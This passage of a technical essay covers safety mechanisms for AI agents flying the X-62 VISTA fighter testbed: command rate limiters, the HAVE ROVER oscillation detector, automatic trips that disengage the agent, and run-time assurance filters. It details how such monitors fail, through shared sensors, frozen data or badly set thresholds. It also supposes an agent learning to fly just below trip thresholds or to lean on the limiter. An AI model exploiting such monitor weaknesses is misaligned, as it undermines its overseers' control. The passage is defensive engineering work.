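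Johnson's simulations show how much this depends on the airframe. He modelled four aircraft, from stable to unstable, and added enough stabilising feedback to each that all four responded identically as long as the actuators kept up. He then had a simulated pilot track sudden jumps in a target pitch angle, with the tail limited to moving at 60 degrees per second. The two most stable aircraft never developed a sustained oscillation, even with jumps of 50 degrees. The third developed one when the jumps exceeded 18 degrees. The fourth went out of control above 14.5 degrees, because it reverted to its unstable natural motion when the actuator saturated.

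These four aircraft would have shown no difference in a gentle test. Faster actuators help, but they may not be enough to prevent oscillation. Johnson puts VISTA's maximum actuator rate at about 69 degrees per second after its hydraulic upgrade, and cites a finding that the YF-23 fighter was still prone to oscillation at 135 degrees per second.

It is therefore safer to limit the agent's command before it joins the stabilising feedback than to limit their sum. A saturated limiter then delays the agent's command without affecting the stabilising loop. The cap should also be high enough that ordinary manoeuvres never reach it. A load-factor command that swings 2 g either side of its average at 3 radians per second changes at up to 6 g per second, so a cap of 10 g per second doesn't affect it. At 6 radians per second, the peak rate is 12 g per second and the limiter starts to saturate.

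### Detecting an oscillation: HAVE ROVER

Software could detect and stop an oscillation that a limiter can help start. The Test Pilot School tried this with human pilots on VISTA in October 2001, in a project called HAVE ROVER, which Johnson's thesis reports. A pilot-induced oscillation is one that the pilot's corrections sustain, usually because the aircraft responds so late that each correction makes things worse. It usually stops if the pilot lets go of the controls.

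The detector, ROVER (Real-time Oscillation VERifier), came from Hoh Aeronautics. It finds successive peaks in the pitch rate and in the pilot's command to the elevator (the horizontal tail, on an F-16), then tests four conditions:

| Condition | Threshold in flight | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate, from peak to trough | at least 12°/s | at least 15°/s |
| Commanded elevator angle, from peak to trough | at least 5° | at least 4° |
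| Lag of pitch rate behind command | at least 65° | at least 105° |
| Frequency of the pitching motion | 1 to 8 rad/s | 1 to 8 rad/s |

The first two filter out the small corrections of ordinary flying. The third uses phase lag to distinguish an aircraft that is following its pilot from one that is falling behind. The lag in degrees is the delay between the peak command and the peak pitch rate, divided by the period of the oscillation and multiplied by 360. If the pitch rate peaks 0.4 seconds after the command in a two-second cycle, the lag is 72 degrees. The frequency band comes from past severe cases, all of which fell within it.

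When all four conditions held, the software switched a notch filter into the pilot's pitch command. A notch filter weakens signals in a chosen band of frequencies and passes the rest. This one had the transfer function

$$\frac{(s+2.5)^2(s+8)^2}{(s+0.6)^2(s+33)^2},$$

which cuts a command at 3.5 radians per second by 90 percent. The idea was to take the pilot out of the loop at the frequency of the oscillation while still allowing slow inputs, such as a steady pull away from the ground.

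Twelve evaluation sorties followed, six of them with a T-38 jet as the target. Each of the four pilots flew from the front seat, with a safety pilot behind. They tracked a moving symbol on the head-up display or kept a gunsight on the T-38, first trying to remove all error and then using whatever technique worked best. Between runs the team changed the simulated airframe, the surface rate limit and an added delay of up to 200 milliseconds. The team used the pilots' ratings to decide whether an oscillation had occurred.

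The team first scored the detector with the filter switched off. It was right in 114 of 158 runs, or 72 percent, against a goal of 80 percent. It fired in 96 of the 105 runs where the pilots reported an oscillation, but also in 35 of the 53 where they reported none. The overall score makes the detector look better than it is, because an alarm that went off in every run would have been right 66 percent of the time.

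The detector was more likely to give a false alarm when pilots flew aggressively. Among runs without an oscillation, it gave a false alarm in 17 of 20 when pilots tried to remove all error, and in 18 of 33 when they could use their own technique. Two pilots flew the same configuration and both reported no oscillation, but the more aggressive pilot's run met all four of the detector's conditions, while the other's met only two.

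After the flights, the team searched for better thresholds and reached 82 percent, counting only the runs in which pilots used their own technique. The original settings had scored 68 percent on those runs, so the improvement is 14 points rather than 10. False alarms fell sharply, but the share of real oscillations detected in those runs also fell, from 84 to 76 percent. The team chose the new thresholds using the same runs it scored them on, so the score would probably be somewhat lower on new flights.

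The filter had mixed results and missed the team's goal of improving pilots' oscillation ratings in 80 percent of comparisons. In the most demanding tracking, ratings improved in 39 of 67 comparisons, stayed the same in 20 and got worse in 8. When pilots used their own technique, ratings improved in 20 of 47 comparisons and got worse in 3.

The worse ratings came mainly from the filter switching off. The pilot was often still holding a large input, and the full command reached the tail at once. This could start a second oscillation, larger than the first. Ten of the eleven worse cases had no added delay to soften the jump, and in seven the aircraft's safety trips disengaged the simulation. Johnson suggests fading the filter out and narrowing its band.

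Pilots also complained that they had very little control even over slow movements while the filter was on, which a narrower band would address. The transfer function supports this complaint, since the filter removes almost half of a command at only 0.6 radians per second, or one cycle every ten seconds. The detector also smoothed its inputs heavily to keep noise from creating false peaks, which delayed detection by about half a second, or more than a quarter of a cycle at 3.5 radians per second.

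### What carries over to an agent

An agent that corrects its aim using sensor readings is a feedback controller, as a pilot is. A saturated rate limiter delays the agent's corrections and reduces their gain, just as it does with a pilot's.

The thresholds do not carry over so easily. The band of 1 to 8 radians per second describes oscillations with human pilots, whose hands move slowly. An agent that updates 20 times a second could sustain the 12-radian-per-second oscillation worked out above, and ROVER would never switch on its filter. The elevator condition would also need a different signal if the agent commands load factor. False alarms could well be more frequent, since the detector was most prone to them during aggressive tracking, which is what developers train a dogfighting agent to do.

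An agent's response to the filter is harder to predict than a pilot's. The pilots saw "PIO" on the display when the filter came on, and could ease off. An agent gets no such warning unless developers include one among its inputs. If its training never included the filter, it may command larger inputs when the aircraft responds less, which would make the jump bigger when the filter switches off. Disengaging the agent may well be a better response to a severe oscillation than filtering its commands.

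A test team can simulate an agent much more accurately than a human pilot, because it can run the same network that will fly the aircraft. Johnson's ground simulations used a simple formula in place of the pilot, and the lag condition was nearly always the last of the four to be met. In the flight example he shows, the lag and frequency conditions were met early and the size conditions last. He attributes the difference to the crude pilot model. With an agent, the team can count false alarms over thousands of simulated fights before the first take-off, although errors in the aircraft model will remain.

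### Training an agent to act smoothly

The alternative is to train an agent that rarely asks for abrupt changes. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$r'_t = r_t - w\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ sets how much smoothness is worth relative to winning. Because the penalty grows with the square of the change, one large jump costs more than several small ones that add up to the same change.

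A related method penalises the network for giving different outputs in similar situations. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues penalised differences in output between successive states and between slightly altered copies of the same state. On a real quadrotor drone, the smoother controller used almost 80 percent less power. Christmann and colleagues compared several methods in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024). Their best combination improved smoothness by about 27 percent, and performance fell by less than 3 percent in the worst case. These results are encouraging for a fighter, but they come from drones, robots and standard simulated tasks, so they don't establish how much agility it would lose.

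Training this way makes large jumps expensive, but it does not forbid them. A simplified agent shows the difference. Suppose that it looks only one step ahead, that the best command for the task is $d_t$, and that it loses $(a_t - d_t)^2$ for missing it. Its best choice is then

$$a_t = \frac{d_t + w\,a_{t-1}}{1 + w}.$$

With $w = 3$, the command moves a quarter of the way towards $d_t$ at each step. If the command is at 1 g and the task requires 3 g, it rises by 0.5 g, which is the most the limiter in the earlier table would allow. If the task requires 9 g, it rises by 2 g in one step, four times the limit. The penalty scales the jump down but does not cap it. It also adds its own delay of about 27 degrees at 3.5 radians per second, though a real agent that plans further ahead could offset some of that delay.

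A real agent may also make a violent input when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty, for instance when it is about to lose the fight. Training does not guarantee smooth behaviour in situations unlike those it covered, and it cannot help if a fault corrupts the command after it leaves the network. The limiter is a few lines of code that apply to every command, and engineers can check them completely.

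An enforced limit matters even more when the test team did not train the agent. ExecutiveGov describes an X-62 project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, that put a third-party agent on the aircraft and tested safety protocols meant to keep autonomous systems within operator-defined limits. The operator can set such limits without knowing which penalties the developer used.

Training the agent to give smooth commands is still worthwhile, because it keeps the limiter from saturating and so avoids most of the lag. Developers should put the limiter in the training simulator and include its last output among the agent's inputs. Otherwise the agent learns to fly an aircraft that responds faster than the real one. If the limiter spends a growing share of time saturated from one test flight to the next, the agent is relying on it to make its commands acceptable, and the team should retrain the agent before loosening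 the cap.

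## Setting the automatic trips that disengage the agent

Safety trips monitor the aircraft itself, so they cover two cases that a rate limiter misses because it checks only the agent's commands. The agent can build up a dangerous turn smoothly while staying well within the rate limit, and software downstream of the limiter can move a control surface violently when the agent has commanded nothing unusual.

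### The sequence of a trip

A trip of this kind has seven steps:

1. The monitor samples the sensors many times a second.
2. It compares each reading with a threshold.
3. If a reading is past its threshold, the monitor waits briefly to confirm that it stays there.
4. The monitor disengages the agent, along with any other experimental software that is flying the aircraft.
5. The ordinary F-16 control laws take over.
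6. Those laws stop the dangerous motion and stabilise the aircraft.
7. The safety pilot flies the aircraft.

The Air Current reports that in the later part of this sequence on VISTA, the trip disengages the experimental system, stabilises the aircraft and then transfers control to the safety pilot. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues plan, the monitor only sends a signal to a control selector, which passes either the agent's or the pilot's commands to the aircraft. Such a simple component is much easier to check than a neural network.

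They also distinguish protections that latch, keeping control until the aircraft meets set criteria, from those that can switch back and forth frequently. A trip should latch, because if the monitor re-engaged the agent as soon as the load factor fell below the threshold, the agent could pull again and trip the monitor several times. In Hobbs and colleagues' plan, a crew member activates the agent for each test point, so after a trip a person decides whether to try again.

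### What the trips monitor

VISTA has more than 200 limits, and Hobbs and colleagues list examples of the variables these limits apply to. The list also covers a variable-stability Learjet, which has different limits, so VISTA may not monitor every variable on it.

| Group | Examples | What a trip can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces | Deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and their rates; horizontal tail rate | Violent commands, or surfaces working at their limits |
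| Airflow | Angle of attack, sideslip (how far the nose points to one side of the direction of flight) | The approach to a departure from controlled flight |
| Loads | Normal and side load factors, structural limits of the surfaces | Overload of the airframe or the crew |
| Speed and attitude | Airspeed, roll angle, roll rate, yaw angle | Flight outside the test envelope |

The list has only 16 entries. Many probably have several limits each, such as an upper and a lower one, and some of the 200 may concern equipment faults.

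A trip based on tail movement can act early, because the tail moves well before the load factor responds. But the same tail movement produces much more g at high speed than at low speed, so a trip set strictly enough for fast flight would fire constantly in a slow dogfight. Load factor responds later but measures the overload directly, so it makes sense to monitor both.

Hobbs and colleagues give no thresholds for these variables, and some of the best-documented numbers from VISTA flights are for other protections. The range of 0.2 to 4 g in September 2024 limited the filter's commands, and the ROVER detector's thresholds determined when a notch filter switched on. Singletary and colleagues wanted their g limiter to prevent safety trips as well as pilot discomfort, so the load-factor trips were presumably set somewhat outside the 0.2 to 4 g range.

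### How far below the limit to set a threshold

A trip that fires exactly at the limit fires too late, because the load factor keeps rising while the monitor responds. Let $x_{\text{lim}}$ be the limit, $r$ the fastest rate at which the monitored quantity can approach it, and $t_d$ the total delay between crossing the threshold and withdrawing the agent's command. The quantity then rises by a further $x_{\text{over}}$ before it turns back, because the aircraft is still rotating. To keep the peak within the limit, engineers need

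$$x_{\text{trip}} = x_{\text{lim}} - r\,t_d - x_{\text{over}}.$$

At a rate of 6 g per second, the load factor rises by 0.9 g during a delay of 0.15 seconds. With an illustrative limit of 7 g, the threshold is therefore 6.1 g before any allowance for overshoot. In the linear F-16 model used earlier to find the deadline for intervening, a load factor increasing at this rate rises by about another 0.3 g after the command ends, which lowers the threshold to about 5.8 g.

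The September 2024 flights show why the overshoot term is necessary. Singletary and colleagues modelled load factor with a first-order lag, which cannot overshoot, and concluded that capping the command would be enough to keep the load factor within the cap. In flight, the command stayed within the cap, but the measured load factor exceeded it by fractions of a g. They attribute this to actuator dynamics more complicated than their model, and suggest either adding a margin or using a better model. A trip threshold derived from the same first-order model would have omitted the overshoot.

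An illustrative delay of 0.15 seconds might include 0.03 seconds to filter the sensor signal, up to 0.02 seconds waiting for the next sample, 0.04 seconds to confirm the reading and 0.06 seconds to switch control. Engineers who allow only for the switching time would set the threshold more than half a g too high.

The worst rate is the hardest term to establish because it depends on what the agent can command. If a limiter caps changes in the load-factor command at 6 g per second, the aircraft's load factor can rise no faster than about that rate. Without a limiter, a sudden 9 g command makes the load factor rise at up to 10 g per second in the linear model. The threshold would then have to be about 4.9 g, and an ordinary 5 g turn would disengage the agent. By allowing a higher threshold, a rate limiter gives the agent almost 1 g more to use.

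But the threshold now depends on the limiter working. If a software fault bypasses the limiter and the agent suddenly commands 9 g, a trip set at 5.8 g lets the aircraft reach about 7.6 g. A safer design would leave enough room between the test limit and the airframe's strength to absorb this overshoot.

Engineers can also let the threshold vary with the rate of change. They would trip the agent when

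$$x + \dot{x}\,t_d \geq x_{\text{lim}} - x_{\text{over}}.$$

A trip whose threshold falls as the load factor rises faster still fires at 5.8 g when the load factor is rising at 6 g per second, but lets an aircraft tightening its turn at 1 g per second reach about 6.5 g. The disadvantage is that sensor noise can also lower the threshold. If two readings taken 0.02 seconds apart differ by 0.1 g because of sensor error, the aircraft appears to be loading up at 5 g per second, and the threshold drops by 0.75 g. Smoothing the readings removes some of the noise but adds delay. A fixed threshold is probably a better starting point, unless it prevents the agent from flying the manoeuvres under test.

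### How a persistence timer affects nuisance trips

A nuisance trip disengages the agent when the aircraft is in no danger. The team loses a test point, so Hobbs and colleagues count an unnecessary or premature switch to the pilot as an unsafe action. They expect such switches when the aircraft flies close to a limit and the sensor readings are noisy. Frequent nuisance trips may also tempt a team to raise the thresholds until the trips no longer protect the aircraft.

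Nuisance trips add up quickly when there are many monitors. If each of 200 limits causes one nuisance trip in 1,000 flight hours, together they cause one every five hours. VISTA made 334 flights in 1999–2001, totalling about 450 hours, according to Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*. At that illustrative rate, it would have had about 90 nuisance trips, or roughly one every four flights.

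A persistence timer reduces false trips by requiring several consecutive readings past the threshold. If random noise pushes one reading in 44 past the threshold and the errors are independent, three readings in a row will all be past it only about once in 85,000 times. But at 50 samples per second, each additional reading delays a genuine trip by 0.02 seconds, during which a load factor rising at 6 g per second climbs by 0.12 g. To protect the same limit, the threshold has to be lowered by that amount for each additional reading, which makes it easier for noise to cross.

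The table below shows the combined effect for an aircraft in a steady 5.5 g turn. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 g, and the three-reading case has the same total delay as above, 0.15 seconds.

| Consecutive readings required | Threshold that protects 7 g | Average time between nuisance trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.04 g | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 5.92 g | 51 minutes |
| 3 | 5.80 g | 29 minutes |
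| 4 | 5.68 g | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 5.56 g | 6 seconds |

A timer of two readings works best here. With a longer timer, the threshold has to be set further from the limit to still protect it, and this causes more nuisance trips than the extra noise rejection prevents. Lengthening the timer without moving the threshold makes the nuisance trips disappear, but the trip then no longer protects the limit.

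The best confirmation period differs between variables. Airspeed can have a long one because, if it falls by 10 knots per second, waiting half a second uses up only 5 knots. For surface rates and load factor, there may be time for only a few samples. A confirmation period also does little to prevent trips caused by gusts that outlast it, since the load is real even if it is harmless.

Johnson's team faced the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections when it retuned ROVER. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that engineers set acceptable rates for both errors during design. This is better than adjusting the thresholds after each flight with nuisance trips, because everyone aboard notices those, but a trip set to fire too late may go unnoticed for years.

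Training the agent differently can also reduce nuisance trips. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a simulated training run whenever the agent crosses a trip threshold, so that it learns to avoid the threshold. If the simulator has no noise, however, an agent that benefits from high g could learn to fly just below the threshold, where noise in real sensors would trip it constantly. They therefore want the agent to stay within the limits even with noise. In the idealised example above, an agent that turns at 5.2 g rather than 5.5 g almost never causes a nuisance trip with the two-reading setting, so giving up 0.3 g seems reasonable if it lets the test run to the end.

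### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor is most useful when its failures are independent of the agent's. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command on one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to respond to one in 10,000 of those commands. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in a million. But if 1 percent of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also disables the monitor, both happen on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

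The agent and the monitor can fail together if they share a sensor, a computer or software. If a shared angle-of-attack sensor sticks at 8 degrees, the agent may keep pulling to reach 15 degrees while the monitor reads a safe 8. A shared computer can stop both programs at once if it fails. Shared software can give both the same wrong answer, for instance if it treats a speed in feet per second as knots. The monitor would then read 500 knots when the aircraft was flying at 296, and an aircraft about to stall would appear to have plenty of speed.

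VISTA has good separation in its computers. In the 2001 layout described earlier, the monitors act in the F-16's flight-control computer, not in the variable stability system. They share that computer with the F-16's own control laws, but this matters less because if the computer fails completely, a trip has no working control laws to revert to.

In its 2005 data sheet, Calspan describes a "quad-redundant" VISTA Integrity Monitor, which protects the limits of both the simulation system and the aircraft. Four channels do the same job, so a fault in one should not disable the monitor. This redundancy protects against broken hardware but not against a mistake common to all four channels, such as a wrong threshold.

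The trip software also seems well separated from the experimental system, because engineers have changed much of that system without rebuilding the trips, which would have been difficult if the two shared much code. Weingarten reports that the variable stability system received new Intel-based computers under a 1999–2004 contract. Engineers replaced the system again in the 2022 upgrade but kept the trips from the late 1990s, and Calspan called the unmodified aircraft safety systems the "ultimate risk mitigator" for AI tests.

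Sensors are the weaker point, at least in the design by Hobbs and colleagues. The aircraft sends the same state report to the agent, the safety filter, the monitor and the crew, so an error in it could mislead the agent and both automatic protections at once. The crew's only other source is the view outside, and Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to compare it with the instruments. This should catch a wrong altitude or an aircraft missing from the report, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong angle of attack, which a pilot cannot judge accurately by looking out of the window. It is unclear from Calspan's data sheet whether VISTA's monitor has its own sensors.

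Engineers can reduce this weakness without installing a second set of sensors by checking whether the readings agree with one another. Lift depends on angle of attack and airspeed, so if the readings show an aircraft pulling 6 g at moderate speed with an angle of attack of 2 degrees, at least one of them is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues require a similar reasonableness check on the filter's inputs, based on recent history and the aircraft's limits, and the monitor would benefit from one too.

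Hobbs and colleagues require the agent, filter, monitor and control selector to stay synchronised, for example by using the same clock, so that none of them acts on an old state. If they share a clock, a fault in it could affect all four. The plan also sends the safety pilot's request to disengage the agent through the monitor, so a frozen monitor could block both the automatic trip and the pilot's switch. To guard against this, they require the monitor to default to pilot control if it develops a fault, and the control selector to do the same if it receives nothing from the filter. These defaults should give the pilot control when the equipment fails, but a default that depends on detecting a fault will not help if the fault goes undetected.

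### What the handover feels like

Gray, the chief test pilot, has flown as a safety pilot on VISTA. He told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" and "you have to almost take a breath for a second", but he also said the trips protect the aircraft very well.

The linear model shows roughly why that second is uncomfortable. Suppose the trip withdraws the agent's command at 6.7 g, while the load factor is rising at 6 g per second, and the F-16 control laws receive a command for 1 g. The load factor climbs for another tenth of a second and peaks at 7 g. Half a second after the trip, it is still 5 g. It takes almost a second to fall below 2 g, then dips to about 0.6 g, so the crew briefly feel light in their seats. The real F-16 control laws would change the details, but no controller can stop the aircraft's rotation instantly.

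The aircraft's attitude takes longer to recover than its load factor. If the trip happens with the nose 45 degrees below the horizon, returning to 1 g removes the overload but leaves the aircraft in a dive, and somebody still has to pull it out. This is one reason to stabilise the aircraft before handing it over. A startled pilot who takes control during the dive may push or pull against a recovery that is already working.

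The position of the safety pilot's stick also matters. Hobbs and colleagues expect the safety pilot to provide a backup control signal continuously, in parallel with the agent, and the aircraft receives that signal when the selector switches. A tense pilot who is unintentionally holding the stick back would replace the agent's pull with another one. Pilots' held inputs caused similar trouble when Johnson's notch filter switched off.

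It is better for a trip to cut off the agent at once and have the new controller start from the current surface positions, so that the surfaces move smoothly. Fading out the agent's command would also soften the jolt, but an even fade over 0.3 seconds has roughly the same effect as delaying the trip by 0.15 seconds. At 6 g per second, that uses up another 0.9 g of margin.

The pilot also has to know that the trip has happened, so the status display needs as much care as the switch. Hobbs and colleagues consider a monitor that displays the wrong status. If it shows that the agent is still flying after a trip, the pilot may not realise that they need to fly the aircraft. If it wrongly shows that the agent has disengaged, the pilot may try to take over and abandon a test that was going well.

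### How trips fail

A trip can fail even when every component works, because its threshold is wrong. The right threshold depends partly on what the aircraft is carrying. Weingarten reports that engineers integrated the variable stability system with Maverick and AIM-9X missiles for training flights. External loads often lower an airframe's load factor limit. If a heavy load lowered the limit from 7 g to 5.5 g and nobody updated the 5.8 g threshold, the aircraft would exceed its limit before the trip fired. A threshold can also be wrong for a new agent that can command faster changes than engineers assumed when they calculated the worst rate.

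Stale data is harder to spot. If a sensor or the software behind it stops updating, the monitor keeps comparing the last reading with the threshold, and a frozen reading of 5 g looks like a steady, safe turn. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 1.2 g to the peak when the load factor is rising at 6 g per second, so the trip designed to hold 7 g would allow 8.2 g. Persistence makes no difference, because a frozen value never crosses the threshold. Each reading needs a time stamp or a counter, and the monitor should disengage the agent when the data is too old. The permitted age must be counted in the same delay budget as all the other delays.

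Other failures occur because each trip checks only one variable. An aircraft rolling at 180 degrees per second while pulling 5.5 g would not set off a roll trip set at 200 degrees per second or a load trip set at 5.8 g. But rolling adds load to one wing, so the combination could still overstress that wing. Engineers can lower the g threshold as the roll rate increases, but only for the combinations they think of. The 16 entries in Hobbs and colleagues' list alone make 120 pairs and 560 groups of three.

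Altitude is a harder case because the danger depends on what the aircraft will do next. The diving aircraft described earlier was still within every limit when it had almost no time left to start its pull-out, so a trip based on altitude alone would have disengaged the agent far too late. A filter that predicts the recovery path handles such cases better.

Keeping some variables within limits can also push others toward unsafe values. In the September 2024 flights, the filter kept the aircraft within its altitude and airspace limits and approximately within its load factor limits, yet Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. They suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch angle. The filter was not designed to prevent the loss of speed, but a low-airspeed trip would presumably have ended such a test before the aircraft became too slow. A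 broad set of simple trips therefore remains useful even with a sophisticated filter.

The most difficult failure is a trip that works as designed but fires at a dangerous moment. For example, two aircraft may be turning together at 5 g, 100 metres apart, with the agent flying the inside one. If a trip returns that aircraft to 1 g, its path straightens and it moves outwards towards the other. The difference of 4 g is an acceleration of 39 metres per second squared, which closes the gap in less than three seconds, even allowing for the time the load factor takes to fall. The trip protects the airframe from an overload but creates a risk of collision, and a nuisance trip creates that risk when there was no danger to prevent.

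The monitor in Hobbs and colleagues' plan cannot take this into account, because it checks only the aircraft's own state. The trip also disengages the safety filter, which provides automatic collision avoidance. An overload trip close to the lead aircraft would therefore leave the safety pilot to avoid a collision alone, in the first confusing second after the handover. Hobbs and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring the filter to work within the monitor's limits, so that an avoidance manoeuvre does not cause a trip.

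A sensor fault or a gust can still cause a trip. A test team can allow for this by choosing a minimum separation that remains safe if the agent disengages at any moment, and by briefing the other pilot on where the aircraft will go when it does. This would be better than disabling the trips near other aircraft, where a violent command is most dangerous. In the example above, doubling the distance to 200 metres would give the pilots about one more second.

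## Correcting unsafe manoeuvres while the agent keeps flying

Software can change a dangerous command, or override it for a few seconds, and then let the agent carry on. A safety trip can only switch the agent off, which ends the test point and does not steer the aircraft away from whatever the agent was about to hit.

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. A simple component that they can check supervises a controller too complicated to check, and intervenes when the controller is about to break a safety limit. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, treat the controller as a black box, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, and the supervisor as a white box, whose workings engineers know completely. Hobbs and Li expect this to be the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, since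 nobody can yet prove enough about a neural network to certify it directly.

The standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It sets out ways to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Hobbs and Li call the two versions the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The X-62A carries a crew, so the standard is probably more useful to its engineers as a design guide than as a set of requirements.

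### Switching or filtering

A switching design does not change the agent's commands until the situation becomes dangerous, then flies a pre-planned backup manoeuvre and returns control to the agent. A filtering design makes smaller changes to the agent's commands. The safety trips are also a switching design, but they hand the aircraft to a person.

Suppose an agent is flying almost parallel to an airspace boundary but has drifted five degrees towards it. Once the aircraft is banked at 60 degrees, a 2 g turn corrects five degrees in little more than a second. If the system instead completes a half-turn as its backup manoeuvre, the aircraft turns for 46 seconds and ends up facing the wrong way. A filter can make the small correction and let the agent continue along the boundary.

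Switching is easier to check because engineers know in advance exactly what the aircraft will do. It suits dangers an aircraft rarely faces, such as hitting the ground. Filtering suits limits an agent will reach repeatedly, which in a dogfight could be most of them.

### Auto GCAS, a switching system in service

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used the switching approach since late 2014. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed it to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, citing Air Force statistics.

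The system predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and a model of its performance, then compares that path with a digital terrain map. According to AFRL, it scans the ground around the projected path as well as directly beneath the aircraft. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level before pulling 5 g, because pulling while upside down would drive the aircraft into the ground faster.

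A hypothetical example shows how late the recovery can start. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is banked at 90 degrees in a 30-degree dive over flat ground, so it is sinking at 125 metres per second.

| Stage of the recovery | Height lost |
|---|---|
| Rolling to wings level in half a second | about 60 m |
| Waiting for the load factor to build | about 60 m |
| Pulling out at 5 g | 210 m |
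| Total | about 330 m |

The system would therefore have to act by about 330 metres, plus a margin for errors in the map and the prediction. A pilot who wanted to begin two seconds earlier would begin at 580 metres. The system avoids interrupting deliberate low flying by waiting until after a competent pilot would have acted.

Hobbs and Li report that the collision-avoidance system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions, the system's purpose, last. When the system cannot confirm that its data is good, this ranking favours leaving the pilot alone, even though the system will sometimes miss a real collision. The designers had a practical reason for this caution. In one study of pilots' trust in ground-collision avoidance, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off, so it would no longer save anyone.

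That ranking depends on the pilot usually being right, so it is less convincing when the system supervises an untested agent. An unnecessary intervention during testing loses a test point, which is much less serious than one in combat, so a test team could reasonably accept more interference in exchange for fewer missed dangers.

The system's service record is good. Air Combat Command says that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 flights of development testing, which ended in autumn 2010. In 2023 Hobbs and Li counted 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. The count appears not to have risen since, as JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* also gives "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft". AFRL claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but this is the developer's own estimate. The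 F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will get it next, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but it shows that pilots will accept software that takes control from them, as long as it does so rarely and for an obvious reason. An agent that manoeuvres close to its limits for minutes at a time needs a less abrupt form of correction.

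### The safe set and the barrier condition

As the earlier dive example showed, checking the limits alone is not enough for a filter to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers therefore look for a safe set, the states from which the aircraft can still stay within its limits from then on. They describe this set with a function $h(x)$ of the aircraft's state $x$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

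The filter then allows only commands $u$ that satisfy the barrier condition,

$$\dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that engineers choose. If $h$ is a distance of 200 metres and $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second, the distance may shrink by at most 40 metres per second. At 20 metres it may shrink by only 4 metres per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The aircraft can approach the edge but never cross it. A function for which some command always satisfies this condition is a control barrier function.

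Choosing $h$ takes some care. For an altitude floor, the obvious choice is the height above the floor, $z$. But the rate of change of height is the climb rate $\dot z$, and a new load factor command doesn't change the climb rate instantly, so the condition would place no restriction on the command. A better choice also counts the descent that is already under way:

$$h = z + \frac{\dot z}{\alpha}.$$

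With its wings level and in a shallow descent, the aircraft accelerates upwards at $g(n-1)$, where $n$ is the load factor. Putting this into the barrier condition gives a minimum for the command:

$$n \geq 1 - \frac{2\alpha\dot z + \alpha^2 z}{g}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.2 per second, the minimum changes as follows.

| Height above the floor | Descent rate | Lowest load factor allowed |
|---|---|---|
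| 400 m | 30 m/s | 0.6 g |
| 200 m | 0 | 0.2 g |
| 200 m | 30 m/s | 1.4 g |
| 200 m | 40 m/s | 1.8 g |

At 400 metres the agent may keep descending at the same rate, which takes 1 g. At 200 metres it has to start levelling off. If it commands a 3 g pull at either height, the command passes unchanged.

### Finding the nearest safe command

When the agent's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. It solves

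$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha\,h(x).$$

This is a quadratic programme, because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the constraint is linear in the command. If the agent commands only load factor, the solution is the larger of its command and the minimum the constraint allows. If it commands both load factor and roll rate, the allowed commands lie on one side of a straight line, and the filter moves any command on the other side to the nearest point on that line.

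No search is necessary when there is a single constraint. Let $a$ be the amount by which the agent's command satisfies the condition, negative if it fails, and let the vector $b$ say how strongly each command affects $\dot h$. The solution is

$$u = u_{\text{agent}} + \frac{\max(0,-a)}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b.$$

Which command is "nearest" depends on the units, since a change of 1 g is hardly equivalent to a change of one degree per second. Engineers therefore weight the commands, and the weights determine how the aircraft avoids trouble. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* penalises a change in pitch rate 36 times as heavily as an equal change in roll rate, so the filter tends to use roll where possible.

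An aircraft usually has several limits at once. The same study merges them into one function so that it can keep the simple formula. This function approximates the smallest of the separate margins and never overstates it. With the study's settings and three limits, it can understate that margin by up to 157 metres, so the filter may begin to act that much earlier than necessary.

### Why limited controls make the safe set hard to find

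The quadratic programme as written does not include limits on the commands the aircraft can carry out. The control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, the wing can produce only so much lift, and the test team may cap the load factor, so the condition can require a manoeuvre that the aircraft cannot fly.

Suppose the cap is 4 g and an engineer chooses $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, so that the agent can dive close to the floor before the filter reacts. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, 250 metres above the floor, is then on the edge of the supposed safe set. Staying inside it would take about 8 g. Even if the load factor builds instantly, a 4 g pull-out loses 278 metres, so the aircraft goes through the floor.

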